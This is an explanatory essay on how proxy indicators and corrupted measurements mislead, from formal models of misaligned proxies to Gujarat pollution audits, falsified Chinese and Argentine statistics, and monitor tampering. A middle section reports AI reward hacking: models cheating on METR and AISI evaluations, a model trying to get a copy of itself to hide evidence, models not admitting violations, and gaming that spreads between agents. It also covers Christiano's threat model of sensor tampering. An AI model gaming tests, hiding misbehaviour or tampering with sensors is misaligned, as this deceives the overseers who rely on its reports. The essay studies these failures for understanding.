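Every practical indicator leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies when this does serious harm, using a mathematical model in which a human gives a robot an incomplete goal. The state of the world, $s$, has $L$ features that the human cares about, and true utility $U(s)$ increases in each of them. Limited resources impose a constraint $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also increases in each feature. Each feature $i$ has a lowest possible value, $b_i$. The robot maximizes a proxy that depends on only $J$ of the features, with $J < L$.

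Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value in that state. If a missing feature were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a feature in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the optimization would not have settled.

A police force has limited hours in the same way. If its score depends only on burglaries, moving any hour of detectives' time from fraud to burglaries could raise the score. A force that pursued the score without limit would spend as little time on fraud as the rules allow.

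Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. In the simulation, utility rises at first, levels off, and then falls below where it started. The same happens with every other pair of features. If no feature can go below zero, equal values of 5 give a total utility of 20, while putting everything into two features gives each about 7.1, for a total of 14.1.

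In this model, revenue and engagement quality actually rise, and the robot's score records them accurately, with nothing falsified. The harm comes entirely from what the score leaves out, so the model is nearly the opposite of the vault story.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a general condition for serious harm. It concerns the set of states that reach a given level of utility and satisfy the resource constraint, ignoring the lower limits on the features. The condition is that this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every level of utility, so that going far enough in any direction means either falling below that level or running out of resources. They prove that this holds if and only if optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility arbitrarily low, provided that some missing feature can fall far enough.

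In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because of that proviso. Suppose true utility is $x + y$, the proxy is $x$, neither feature can fall below zero, and the constraint is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Maximizing the proxy leads to $y = 0$ and $x$ of about 4.25, so true utility is also about 4.25. That is a fall from 6 if the world started at $x = y = 3$, but a rise from 4 if it started at $x = y = 2$, because $y$ could not drop below zero. The compactness condition holds in both cases.

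The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower bound, even though a proxy can still do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get. If utility has a lower bound, every state that satisfies the resource constraint will exceed any utility level set below that bound. The set of these states is unbounded, since a feature can be reduced indefinitely without violating the constraint, so it isn't compact.

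Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in the best possible states, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum. A robot that drives all the missing features to their minimum then can't reach the best state, though it may still improve on the present. Actual Balance is stronger, requiring that some missing feature is above its minimum now and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. When this condition holds, optimizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than they were at the start. In the numerical example, Actual Balance holds for the start at $x = y = 3$ but not for the start at $x = y = 2$.

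For the police, Actual Balance would mean that detectives now do some useful work on fraud, and that no fall in burglaries could make up for cutting that work to the minimum. That seems plausible for a reasonably well-run city, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics. The results also concern only the long run. Neth points out that they don't show how quickly the harm comes, and that the model leaves out uncertainty and strategic interaction. A city that spends a few years pushing moderately hard to lower its burglary figure may well benefit.

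An indicator can also do harm even when it includes everything that matters. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines proxies that give some credit for a means to the real goal as well as for the goal itself. In its main example, reaching the goal earns a large reward $M$, but the agent then spends a very long time in a common state, which lowers its average reward. The agent can average $M/20$ by staying at the intermediate step, which is more than it would average by pursuing the goal. Even a slight confusion of means and ends can therefore cause severe misalignment. A police force that earns a little credit for every open investigation might likewise have reason to keep them open.

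Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is to keep changing the proxy. They show that, under their compactness condition, the human can reach the best state by always directing the robot to the features where a change currently matters most and least, while the others stay constant. Neth objects that this requires measuring every feature and knowing how much it matters, and people use proxies because they can't do that. He suggests that people instead stop optimizing when things are getting worse overall, and then look for a better proxy. This only requires a rough sense of whether things are getting better or worse, although even that can be hard to get when the effects are slow or mixed with those of other causes.

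Corrupted measurements make this rule harder to follow. In the fraud year, residents would hear from neighbors who had lost money, and the city could add fraud to its figures. If someone also suppressed those complaints, the city would lose the evidence that it needed a better indicator.

### Why Christiano expects sensor tampering to come late

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman questioned Christiano's idea of AI systems that choose actions by how acceptable people find the predicted videos, objecting that Christiano himself had described how such a design fails. Christiano had written earlier that what reaches the sensors is far less constrained than the world itself, so an AI system can produce good-looking results more easily by controlling the sensors. It might secretly work with an outside attacker who corrupts a sensor, or copy itself to another server to help.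 Shulman asked whether Christiano was now very confident that no AI company would build a system with this weakness.

Christiano replied that the earlier text described the problem, not the most likely outcome, because he thought people would probably solve it. If they failed, his median expectation was that they would still prevent the most obvious disasters, including AI systems tampering with the sensors themselves or killing people, for "a long subjective time". He also expected people to have AI systems that could defend them against other AI systems. He reasoned that most plausible ways of corrupting sensors pass through intermediate stages with hints of corruption. A weaker AI system could recognize these hints, and the system responsible would get a low reward. He expected this protection to break down eventually, but quite late.

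The word "subjective" matters because Christiano expected events to move so fast that a lot could happen in little calendar time. He put the gap before a robot takeover at perhaps a year or so. Shulman thought such in-between outcomes would be unstable.

If Christiano is right, the theft from the vault is a good model only for the last stage of the decline he describes. For most of the decline, the cameras work, and the problem is what they don't show. His 2021 story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, largely fits this. It includes early tampering, such as the false messages from the captured city, but machines corrupt the sensors on a large scale only at the end. So early attempts at tampering are compatible with his view, as long as people catch them.

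His argument applies less well to today's human institutions. It relies on a checker that recognizes hints of corruption and penalizes the culprit. In the reclassification year, the hint is the gap between 660 calls and 440 recorded burglaries, which has no effect unless someone compares the two numbers and is willing to act on the difference. The misfiling also requires no skill that might take years to develop, since an officer only has to choose another category on a form. Human institutions can therefore have both poor indicators and corrupted records from the beginning, and fixing one problem may create an opportunity for the other. A city that adds online fraud to its main crime figure improves the indicator, but also gives its police another kind of report that they could misfile.

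## How separate actors produce false good news without a common plan

Unlike the vault, a society has no single planner. Thousands of people each control a small part of the record, and most of them never meet, yet the combined record can make conditions look far better than they are. A police officer, for example, can file a burglary under the wrong offense without knowing what any other officer is doing.

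Incentives and selection can both produce false good news without a planner. Incentives lead each actor to consider whether faking a good result is easier than achieving one. Selection changes who the actors are, because employers, customers and voters keep the people whose results look good and replace the rest. Incentives require actors to weigh these options at least roughly, but selection works even if nobody does, so it can fill a profession with people who sincerely believe their own wrong figures.

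### When faking is the cheaper option

Suppose a factory owner must show the authorities that her wastewater is clean. She can install treatment equipment, or she can arrange a false reading. Faking is cheaper if

$$c_f + pF < c_r,$$

where $c_f$ is the cost of faking, $p$ the chance of detection, $F$ the penalty, and $c_r$ the cost of real improvement.

Suppose faking a reading costs the owner 10, equipment that makes a real improvement costs 100, and the penalty for a detected fake is 300. If the authorities detect 40% of fakes, faking costs 10 + 120 = 130 on average, so the owner buys the equipment. If they detect only 20%, faking costs 10 + 60 = 70 on average, so she fakes the reading. The two options cost the same at a detection rate of 30%.

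Detection can fall that far without anyone deciding to tolerate fraud. If inspections always expose fakes, an agency that can inspect 40 factories a year detects 40% of the fakes among 100 factories. If the number of factories grows to 200 and the agency's budget stays the same, it detects 20%. Every owner with the costs above then has a reason to switch to faking, without consulting the others.

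In practice, owners' costs differ, so they would not all switch. Suppose the cost of real improvement is spread evenly between 50 and 150. At 40% detection, faking is cheaper for the 20% of owners whose cost exceeds 130. At 20% detection, it is cheaper for the 80% whose cost exceeds 70.

The cost of real improvement can also change. If faking is detected 40% of the time, an owner whose old equipment raises that cost from 100 to 140 gains a reason to fake her figures. Faking therefore becomes more attractive as the problem becomes harder to fix, which is when people most need accurate figures.

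The inequality leaves out the option of admitting a bad result. If admitting the pollution costs the owner 60 in fines and lost orders, she will admit it at either detection rate, because 60 is less than the cost of faking or improving. If it costs her 200, she will fake or improve instead. A low penalty for admitting pollution keeps the record accurate, but in this example it leaves the water dirty, since the owner would rather pay 60 than spend 100 on equipment. An agency that wants both accurate figures and clean water has to make pollution expensive and faking even more expensive.

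The Alignment Research Center considers applying the same logic to AI systems by hardening sensors until tampering is more difficult than doing the intended task. But it is wary of relying on systems that would tamper if they could. The factory owner illustrates the risk. She behaves well with a 40% chance of detection but would have faked her readings at 20%, and no one could tell that from years of good behavior.

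### Selection without intent

In the next example, nobody responds to incentives. A city hires 100 contractors to repair its roads and renews their contracts each year based on their reports. Ten fake their reports, and the other 90 are honest. Fakers keep their contracts 95% of the time, but honest contractors keep theirs only 80% of the time, because their repairs sometimes fail and they report it. New firms fill the vacancies by copying the survivors, in proportion to how many of each kind are left.

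In the first year, an average of 9.5 fakers and 72 honest contractors survive. The fakers are now 11.7% of the survivors, and they remain 11.7% after the copies arrive. Each round multiplies the ratio of fakers to honest contractors by 0.95/0.80, or 1.1875. If $x_n$ is the share of fakers after $n$ rounds, then

$$\frac{x_n}{1-x_n} = \frac{1}{9} \times 1.1875^n.$$

| Rounds | Share of contractors who fake |
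|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 13 | 51% |
| 20 | 78% |
| 30 | 95% |

No contractor has changed its behavior, and no official wanted false reports. If the city counts renewals as a sign of good work, its figures improve. The renewal rate rises from 81.5% in the first year to about 92% after twenty rounds, while the share of honest contractors falls from 90% to 22%.

The "fakers" needn't be dishonest either. A contractor whose cheap test misses cracks in its repairs will file the same favorable reports as one that invents them, and the city will renew its contract just as often. John and colleagues describe this selection effect.

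The result depends heavily on how the city fills vacancies and how many fakers it detects. If 10% of newcomers are fakers every year, regardless of the share among surviving contractors, the share of fakers levels off at about 31%. Now suppose the city runs a yearly check and dismisses the fakers it catches. If the check catches more than about 16% of the fakers who would otherwise have kept their contracts, fakers survive less often than honest contractors and their share shrinks. A detection rate of 20%, which was too low to deter the factory owner, would reduce the share of fakers from 10% to about 4% in twenty rounds. A check can therefore protect the record even if it deters no one, provided the city dismisses the contractors who fail it.

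### Who pays the auditor

Incentives and selection can affect auditors as well as the people they audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment on this in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its audit firm, which visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler exhaust, and sent the readings to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator could decertify a firm that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

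These safeguards did little. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (just under $500) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors evidently often skipped some of the measurements. Audit firms also had reason to build a reputation for leniency, because plants were more likely to hire a lenient firm.

The researchers worked with the regulator and studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

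- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these repeat measurements back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

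Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system. Their findings there included figures for suspended particles, an air pollutant with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic meter.

| Plants under the old system | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |

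Auditors reported most plants as just below the limit, where a reading counts as compliant without looking suspiciously clean. The back-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a barely compliant number by default than to measure and document a very clean plant. The audits may therefore have hidden some very clean plants as well as many violations. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

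Under the new system, such false reports fell by about 80%. But for suspended particles, 39% of the auditors' readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. They reported higher pollution at plants in the new system than at plants that had hired them directly. For one measure of organic pollution in wastewater, the average difference was equivalent to about 27 milligrams per liter, against a limit of 30. Because this compares each firm with itself, the difference can't be due to more honest firms joining the new system. The experiment is strong evidence that incentives matter, but it doesn't measure how much selection had shaped the old market over the years.

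The cost condition helps to interpret the auditors' behavior. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly would cost an auditor who had not been measuring pollution about 26,000 rupees more per audit, while average pay rose by only 21,000. An auditor could have taken the higher fee, continued to invent readings, and saved the 26,000. The second-year bonus could change an auditor's pay by at most 17,500 rupees per audit, the difference between the highest and lowest rates. For an average audit, neither the higher fee nor the bonus was enough to make honest work more profitable than inventing readings. Fear of losing future work, which back-checks made more realistic, probably contributed to honest reporting.

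The researchers tested the four parts only as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, but they had no control group for it. They also warn that the benefits might fade if the back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

### When accurate reports changed the pollution itself

A similar cost condition applied to the plants. An accurate report of high pollution would lead them to clean up only if they expected the penalties to cost more than the cleanup.

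About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups, including plants that had never filed a report. Pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, although they had reason to think those readings were genuine.

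The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, perhaps because a plant slightly above the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator closed plants, cut off their power or threatened to do so in more than 70% of cases where readings exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where they were below 1.5 times the limit.

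This result matters for the vault comparison because a better record changed the true condition only where someone was willing to act on it. It also gives a reason to care who controls the auditor even when everyone already distrusts the reports. Before the experiment, the regulator, auditors and plants had all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and the regulator's review of them was mostly a formality. But the regulator couldn't tell which plants to punish from general distrust alone.

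### How AI systems game their scores

AI developers also judge AI systems by records of their work, such as automated test results. Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means getting a good score in a way the designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two overlapping kinds. In the first, the score is flawed, and the system follows the rules in a way that defeats their purpose. In the second, the score may be reasonable, but the system avoids the task through a gap in the environment. The first kind roughly corresponds to a poor indicator and the second to a corrupted measurement.

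For example, in June METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. METR counted an attempt as cheating if it improved the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task ruled out. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts.

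| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. Even the strict method counts an undetected cheat as a success. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and behind the newer Claude Mythos. So the choice of scoring rule could change which company appeared to be ahead, even though the model's behavior was the same in each case.

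The evaluation also resembled the audits that the Gujarat experiment set out to change, because the audited party had power over the auditor's report. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post, and the company could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR said that it had not changed its conclusions or tone in response to the review, but that the public should not treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's position influenced the result.

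### Different tests, very different rates

The UK government's AI Security Institute found similar behavior when it ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five cheated without being instructed to, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates are lower bounds, because the institute's automated monitor may have missed some cases.

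The institute found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and thought that training methods mattered a great deal. When it asked the models about their actions, they identified their own violations and called them wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, found a much wider range with its CheatBench test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* lists rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. But CheatBench measures something different. According to 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, the researchers leave a file containing the answer within the model's reach and don't expressly forbid using it. A model that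 takes the answer hasn't done its own work, but it may not have broken a stated rule. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers, told IT Brew that simple instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes help.

These rates do not give the probability that an AI system in a tax office will falsify its accounts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that such rates depend on the tasks and on the software around the model, and it declines to infer from them whether larger models cheat more or less than smaller ones. METR thinks the exact wording of instructions can also change the rate.

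The evidence on intent is mixed. The AI Security Institute does not take cheating to imply an intention to deceive. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a technical report on a model for office-style work, traces the gaming its developers saw mainly to defects in tasks and graders rather than to strategic deception, though it limits that conclusion to models of similar size. METR, however, describes GPT-5.6 Sol as concealing misbehavior, and OpenAI reported cases in which the model tried to instruct another copy to hide evidence. A record can become false whether or not the system intends to deceive, but fixing a defective grader may not be enough if the system also tries to hide what it does.

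METR is somewhat reassured that OpenAI detected and reported such open misbehavior, because more dangerous tendencies might also come to light. METR could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, since those models may have learned to evade detection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a later model, likewise warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Both warnings fit Christiano's doubt about which lesson a system learns from being penalized.

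### Faking that spreads by imitation

In all the tests above, models worked alone. An institution run by AI would have many agents that reuse one another's work, and a habit could spread from one to the rest. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studied whether gaming spreads this way.

Researchers trained four small open models on programming problems and rewarded them for passing automated tests that a program could pass without solving the problem. All four learned to exploit this. The researchers counted a program as gaming the test only if it contained a known trick, passed the ordinary test and failed a stricter test that was immune to those tricks.

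In the next experiment, 14 other models received programs from two of the trained models as examples, always from different problems. When Claude Opus 4.7 saw ten examples from the more influential source, 85% of its own programs gamed the test. The figure was 17% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's rate was low on the first attempt, but when it could revise its failed programs after seeing the test results, it gamed the test in about 25% of those cases.

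Hu and colleagues also derived a condition for the spread. Suppose a small share $x$ of the passing programs are fakes, and each agent sees $k$ of these programs as examples. The chance that an agent sees exactly one fake is then about $kx$. Let $\theta_1$ be the chance that it responds by producing a fake that passes, and $u_0$ the chance that it solves a problem honestly if it sees no fakes. For every 100 attempts, there will be about $100kx\theta_1$ new fakes and $100u_0$ honest solutions. The share of fakes in the next round is therefore approximately

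$$\frac{k\theta_1}{u_0}\,x.$$

A small share of fakes grows if $k\theta_1/u_0$ is greater than 1 and shrinks if it is less than 1. Suppose each agent sees five examples and imitates a single fake 10% of the time. If agents solve 80% of problems honestly, the ratio is 0.625 and faking dies out. If they solve only 30%, it is about 1.67 and faking spreads. Difficult work favors faking here, as it did for the factory owner, but in this case because agents have fewer honest successes to copy.

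In the experiments, honest solutions generally diluted the fakes on the full set of problems, but on hard problems, faking persisted in several chains of agents after the original source had left. In one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, faking increased, and the comments that justified the trick became more common and more persuasive. None of those later agents had been trained to game the tests.

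Hu and colleagues also found a counterpart to the city that renews contracts based on reports. A coordinating agent assigned each problem to one of four programmers after looking at their earlier programs, test results and running costs. Several coordinators, though supposed to get the problems solved correctly, chose the test-gaming programmer more often than an honest version of the same model. They could reward the trick without adopting it themselves. This supports the first half of the contractor example, in which good-looking results bring more work. The experiment doesn't show fakers taking over, because it did not run for many rounds of hiring and replacement. But the assumption that newcomers copy the survivors may fit AI agents better than human firms, because an operator can run any number of identical copies of a successful agent, and the copies will repeat its mistakes.

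The conditions were also artificial. The researchers trained the source models on documents about the testing environment and then on tests they knew to be weak. When they used only one of these steps, the gaming hardly spread to other models. The experiments show that gaming can pass between agents and influence who gets the work, but not how often this happens in a business or a public agency.

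Independent review helped, as it had in Gujarat. A separate agent that accepted or rejected each program blocked most of the fakes, although even the best reviewers also rejected some honest solutions. Most reviewers let more fakes through when they could see that the program had passed the ordinary test, so an institution might do better to keep the favorable figure from its auditors until they have examined the work. But an institution that relies only on its ordinary reports would still have no way to count the fakes its auditors missed. Hu and colleagues could count missed fakes because they had the strict test, just as the Gujarat researchers had the back-checks.

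## Falsified official figures and what exposed them

Governments rarely invite outsiders to repeat their measurements, the way the Gujarat researchers repeated the auditors' readings. Evidence that an official figure is false therefore often comes from something that exists for another purpose, such as the prices supermarkets post online to sell groceries or American weather satellites' night images of city lights. Whether such evidence comes out depends heavily on how much of it the falsifiers also control.

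### Grain reports in the Great Leap Forward

Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to turn China into an industrial power within a few years. Peasants now farmed in large communes, and local officials competed to report record harvests. Before inspections, some officials had peasants transplant the rice from several fields into one so that visitors saw an astonishing crop. As the reports went up through commune, county and province, officials at each level had reason only to raise the figures.

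China's central government announced a harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958. It cut this to 250 million in August 1959 and later settled on about 200 million, so the first figure was almost 90% too high. The state based its grain quotas on the inflated reports. In 1959 the harvest shrank, but the state took a larger share of it, and villages starved. Most estimates of deaths by 1961 are between 15 and 45 million.

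Villagers knew almost at once from their own hunger that the reports were false, but the state controlled nearly every way of passing the news on. When Peng Dehuai, the defense minister, criticized the campaign in the summer of 1959, Mao dismissed him. In Xinyang, one of the worst-hit prefectures, officials blocked roads and intercepted letters. Around 1960 the government stopped publishing most national statistics, and demographers could make good estimates of the deaths only after it released census and fertility data in the early 1980s.

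The size of the gap is uncertain because the figure of 200 million tonnes is also an official one. Historians disagree about how much of the famine to blame on false reports, since the government had also moved farm labor into steelmaking and kept exporting grain.

### Argentina's inflation rate

Argentina's government falsified its inflation rate even though the country had independent economists and supermarkets that published their prices. Inflation passed 12% in 2006, and subsidies and price controls failed to bring it down. According to *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021), the government tried to identify the shops whose prices went into the consumer price index. In January 2007 it took direct control of the statistics institute, INDEC, and fired the people responsible for the index. The falsification lasted until 2015.

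In *Online and Official Price Indexes*, Cavallo (2013) tested the official index by using a program that recorded every price on supermarket websites in five Latin American countries, every day from October 2007 to March 2011. He averaged the price changes within each category of goods and, except in Venezuela, weighted the categories as the official index does. He compared the result with the official figures for food, drinks and household products.

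| Country | Average annual inflation online | Official figure for similar goods |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.00% | 3.19% |
| Venezuela | 27.43% | 29.38% |
| Argentina | 20.14% | 8.38% |

The online and official averages also nearly matched in Brazil and Colombia. In Argentina, the online index more than doubled over the whole period while the official one rose by 35%. A worker whose pay followed the official index would have lost about a third of their purchasing power at the supermarket.

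Because one supermarket may not represent a country, Cavallo built an index from a second shop, which sold only online and to richer customers, and another from goods under price controls. He also copied the basket of basic foods that INDEC used to measure extreme poverty. In every version, prices rose much faster than in the official figures. By March 2011, the basic foods had gone up 91% online and 31% officially. When farmers protesting against an export tax blocked roads and caused food shortages in March 2008, the online price of the basket jumped, but the official price hardly changed.

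The goods he tracked make up just under half of Argentina's consumer price index by weight and exclude most services. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that the official figures for these goods were false than of the exact overall inflation rate.

Cavallo couldn't observe how INDEC altered the index, but he could closely match the official index with one that rose each day by one-third of the online inflation rate. The official rate also rose and fell in step with the online rate. He thinks officials probably changed the totals at the end of the calculation, which only a handful of people saw, instead of altering thousands of individual prices. If so, the price collectors could have kept working honestly, much as a vault's camera can keep working while someone edits the video file.

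The false index also affected other statistics. The official poverty rate was 9.9%, but it came to 25.9% when calculated with online prices. Statisticians calculate economic growth by using a broad price index, the GDP deflator, to remove price increases from the value of output. If the deflator had risen as slowly as official consumer prices, growth would have exceeded 10% for several years, which Cavallo considers impossible to justify. The government let the deflator rise faster, since the media and the public seldom followed it. The two indexes had moved closely together from 1994 to 2006, so their divergence after 2007, visible in the government's own publications, was a further sign of falsification.

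### Reported growth and night lights

Governments may be tempted to inflate economic growth figures, and outsiders can't check these by collecting prices. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compares reported growth with the light that satellites record at night. This is a useful check because richer places usually give off more light and finance ministries don't control the satellites.

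The study doesn't assume that light measures GDP exactly. It asks whether the same increase in light goes with a larger increase in *reported* GDP under an autocracy than under a democracy. In simplified form,

$$\Delta \ln Y = (\beta + \delta A)\,\Delta \ln L,$$

where $Y$ is reported GDP, $L$ is the amount of light, and $A$ is higher in more autocratic countries. The number $\beta$ is the elasticity, roughly the percentage rise in GDP that goes with a 1% rise in light, for a country with $A = 0$. If autocracies and democracies report equally honestly, and light has the same relation to output in both, $\delta$ should be zero.

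According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of a study covering 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%. At those rates, an economy that grew by 49% over 20 years would appear to have grown by 70%.

The main difficulty is that light may have a different relation to economic output in autocracies for reasons other than falsification. In a 2018 draft, Martinez checked economic structure, urbanization, electrification and the capacity of statistical offices, and none of these explained the difference. But *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) finds that the relation varies with the country and the size of the areas compared, and supports using night lights only under certain conditions. *Measuring Quarterly Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Beyer, Hu and Yao, 2022) allows for measurement errors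 in the light data that differ by country.

Such errors add noise to $L$, which lowers the estimated elasticity. If noise makes up a share $s$ of the variation in measured light, a simple regression gives $(1-s)\beta$. Suppose $s$ is 10% in autocracies and one-third in democracies. The estimates would then be $0.90\beta$ and $0.67\beta$, a difference of 35% with no dishonesty. A difference in noise that large would be surprising, but a smaller one could account for part of the result.

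The timing of the gap is the best evidence against an innocent explanation. In the 2018 draft, the gap was larger in years of low growth, before elections and after a country lost its eligibility for foreign aid. Governments had more reason to exaggerate at those times, and it is hard to see why satellite noise would follow the same pattern. But the estimate is an average across autocracies, so it can't show that a particular government falsified its figure in a particular year.

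Night lights can also reveal exaggeration within a country, though only relative to a benchmark. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) estimates the relation between light and GDP from China's national figures and applies it to prefectures, the level of government below the province. From 2011 to 2019, reported local GDP averaged about 2.3 percentage points above the prediction. If the national figures were also too high, the true exaggeration was larger.

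### When machines began reporting the air

Chinese cities provide a sharper test because their pollution reporting changed on a known day. Local environmental bureaus used to collect the readings and send them to the central government, which did not check them. Local officials were evaluated partly on air pollution, and they could leave out very polluted hours or report a lower number. Between 2012 and 2014, the central government had these cities connect their monitoring stations to a national network that transmitted readings in real time.

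In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared pollution readings from just before and just after cities automated their reporting, a method known as regression discontinuity. Real pollution shouldn't jump on the day of the switch, so a jump in the readings suggests earlier underreporting. The study covered 654 stations in 123 cities. It used PM10, the concentration of particles up to 10 micrometers across, because the cities measured it with the same equipment and method before and after.

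Reported PM10 rose by about 35 micrograms per cubic meter, or 35% of the average after automation, and stayed higher over the following year. Greenstone and colleagues used satellite and weather data to estimate that true levels before automation had been 29% above the reported average. Among the 74 cities with good enough data for separate estimates, 33 had a statistically significant rise, and underreporting was more common in poorer and dirtier cities. Nitrogen dioxide readings rose by only 6%, and sulfur dioxide readings did not clearly rise. PM10 nearly always determined the index by which the central government judged a city, so officials had little to gain by understating the other two.

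The study's weakest point is timing. The main deadlines fell on January 1, in the season when China's air is dirtiest, and some cities chose an earlier date. Many also published no PM10 readings for more than two months before the switch, so their earlier readings did not come from just before it. Greenstone and colleagues adjusted for month and weather, and found a larger jump, of 57 micrograms, in the cities that switched exactly on their deadline. The main result also held when they excluded cities with long gaps in their data. A satellite measure of haze showed no jump. That measure is monthly and therefore coarse, but a real one-third rise in pollution would probably have shown up in it.

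The US embassy in Beijing had been publishing its own hourly readings of finer particles since 2008. These readings were usually higher than the official figures, and the resulting public distrust helped bring about the reform.

Many residents seem not to have known how bad the air was, even though they were breathing it. After monitoring was automated, online searches for face masks tripled and searches for air filters rose by 17 to 20%. The new readings may not explain the whole increase, because the government also publicized pollution more at that time. Still, personal experience is a weak safeguard if people can't see how much of a harmful substance they are exposed to.

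### Cotton in the samplers

Automation made it harder to change readings after they were taken, but officials could still interfere with the air that entered the instrument. In Xi'an, the heads of two district environmental offices had staff put cotton in the samplers of automated stations. Daily Pakistan, citing the state news agency Xinhua, dates this to February and March 2016. Caixin Global's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi'an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) reports that a court sent seven people to prison for 15 to 22 months. It describes the case as one of several in which officials faked data to improve their performance appraisals.

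The cotton is the closest real counterpart to the photo over the vault's lens, since the machine correctly measured the filtered air but transmitted false readings for the city. The trick needed constant attention. Officials sometimes took the cotton out when the readings became suspiciously low and put it back when pollution rose. Radio Free Asia's *China Holds Five Officials Over 'Falsification' of Air Monitoring Data* reports that staff were also accused of removing surveillance recordings to hide the tampering. It still came to light because the national monitoring body had already received the readings and noticed that some were abnormal, according to local media cited by NDTV.

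In 2016, the central government also took the running of the stations away from the cities and gave it to six private firms. It paid the firms itself, much as the Gujarat researchers had paid auditors from a central fund. Each firm served cities in several provinces, which should have made it harder to build close ties with any one local government.

Cities found a way around this as well. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2025) examines other contracts that local governments awarded to the six firms. After the reform, the chance that a city awarded a contract in a given quarter to the firm running its monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The effect came from cities whose party secretary was young enough to hope for promotion. After such a contract, reported pollution fell by 3.3 to 5%, while satellite estimates showed no significant change.

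Fines and other penalties for air pollution also became less common at factories near the monitors, compared with those farther away. Officials who could lower the reading had less reason to confront large polluters, so the false figures may have delayed real improvements.

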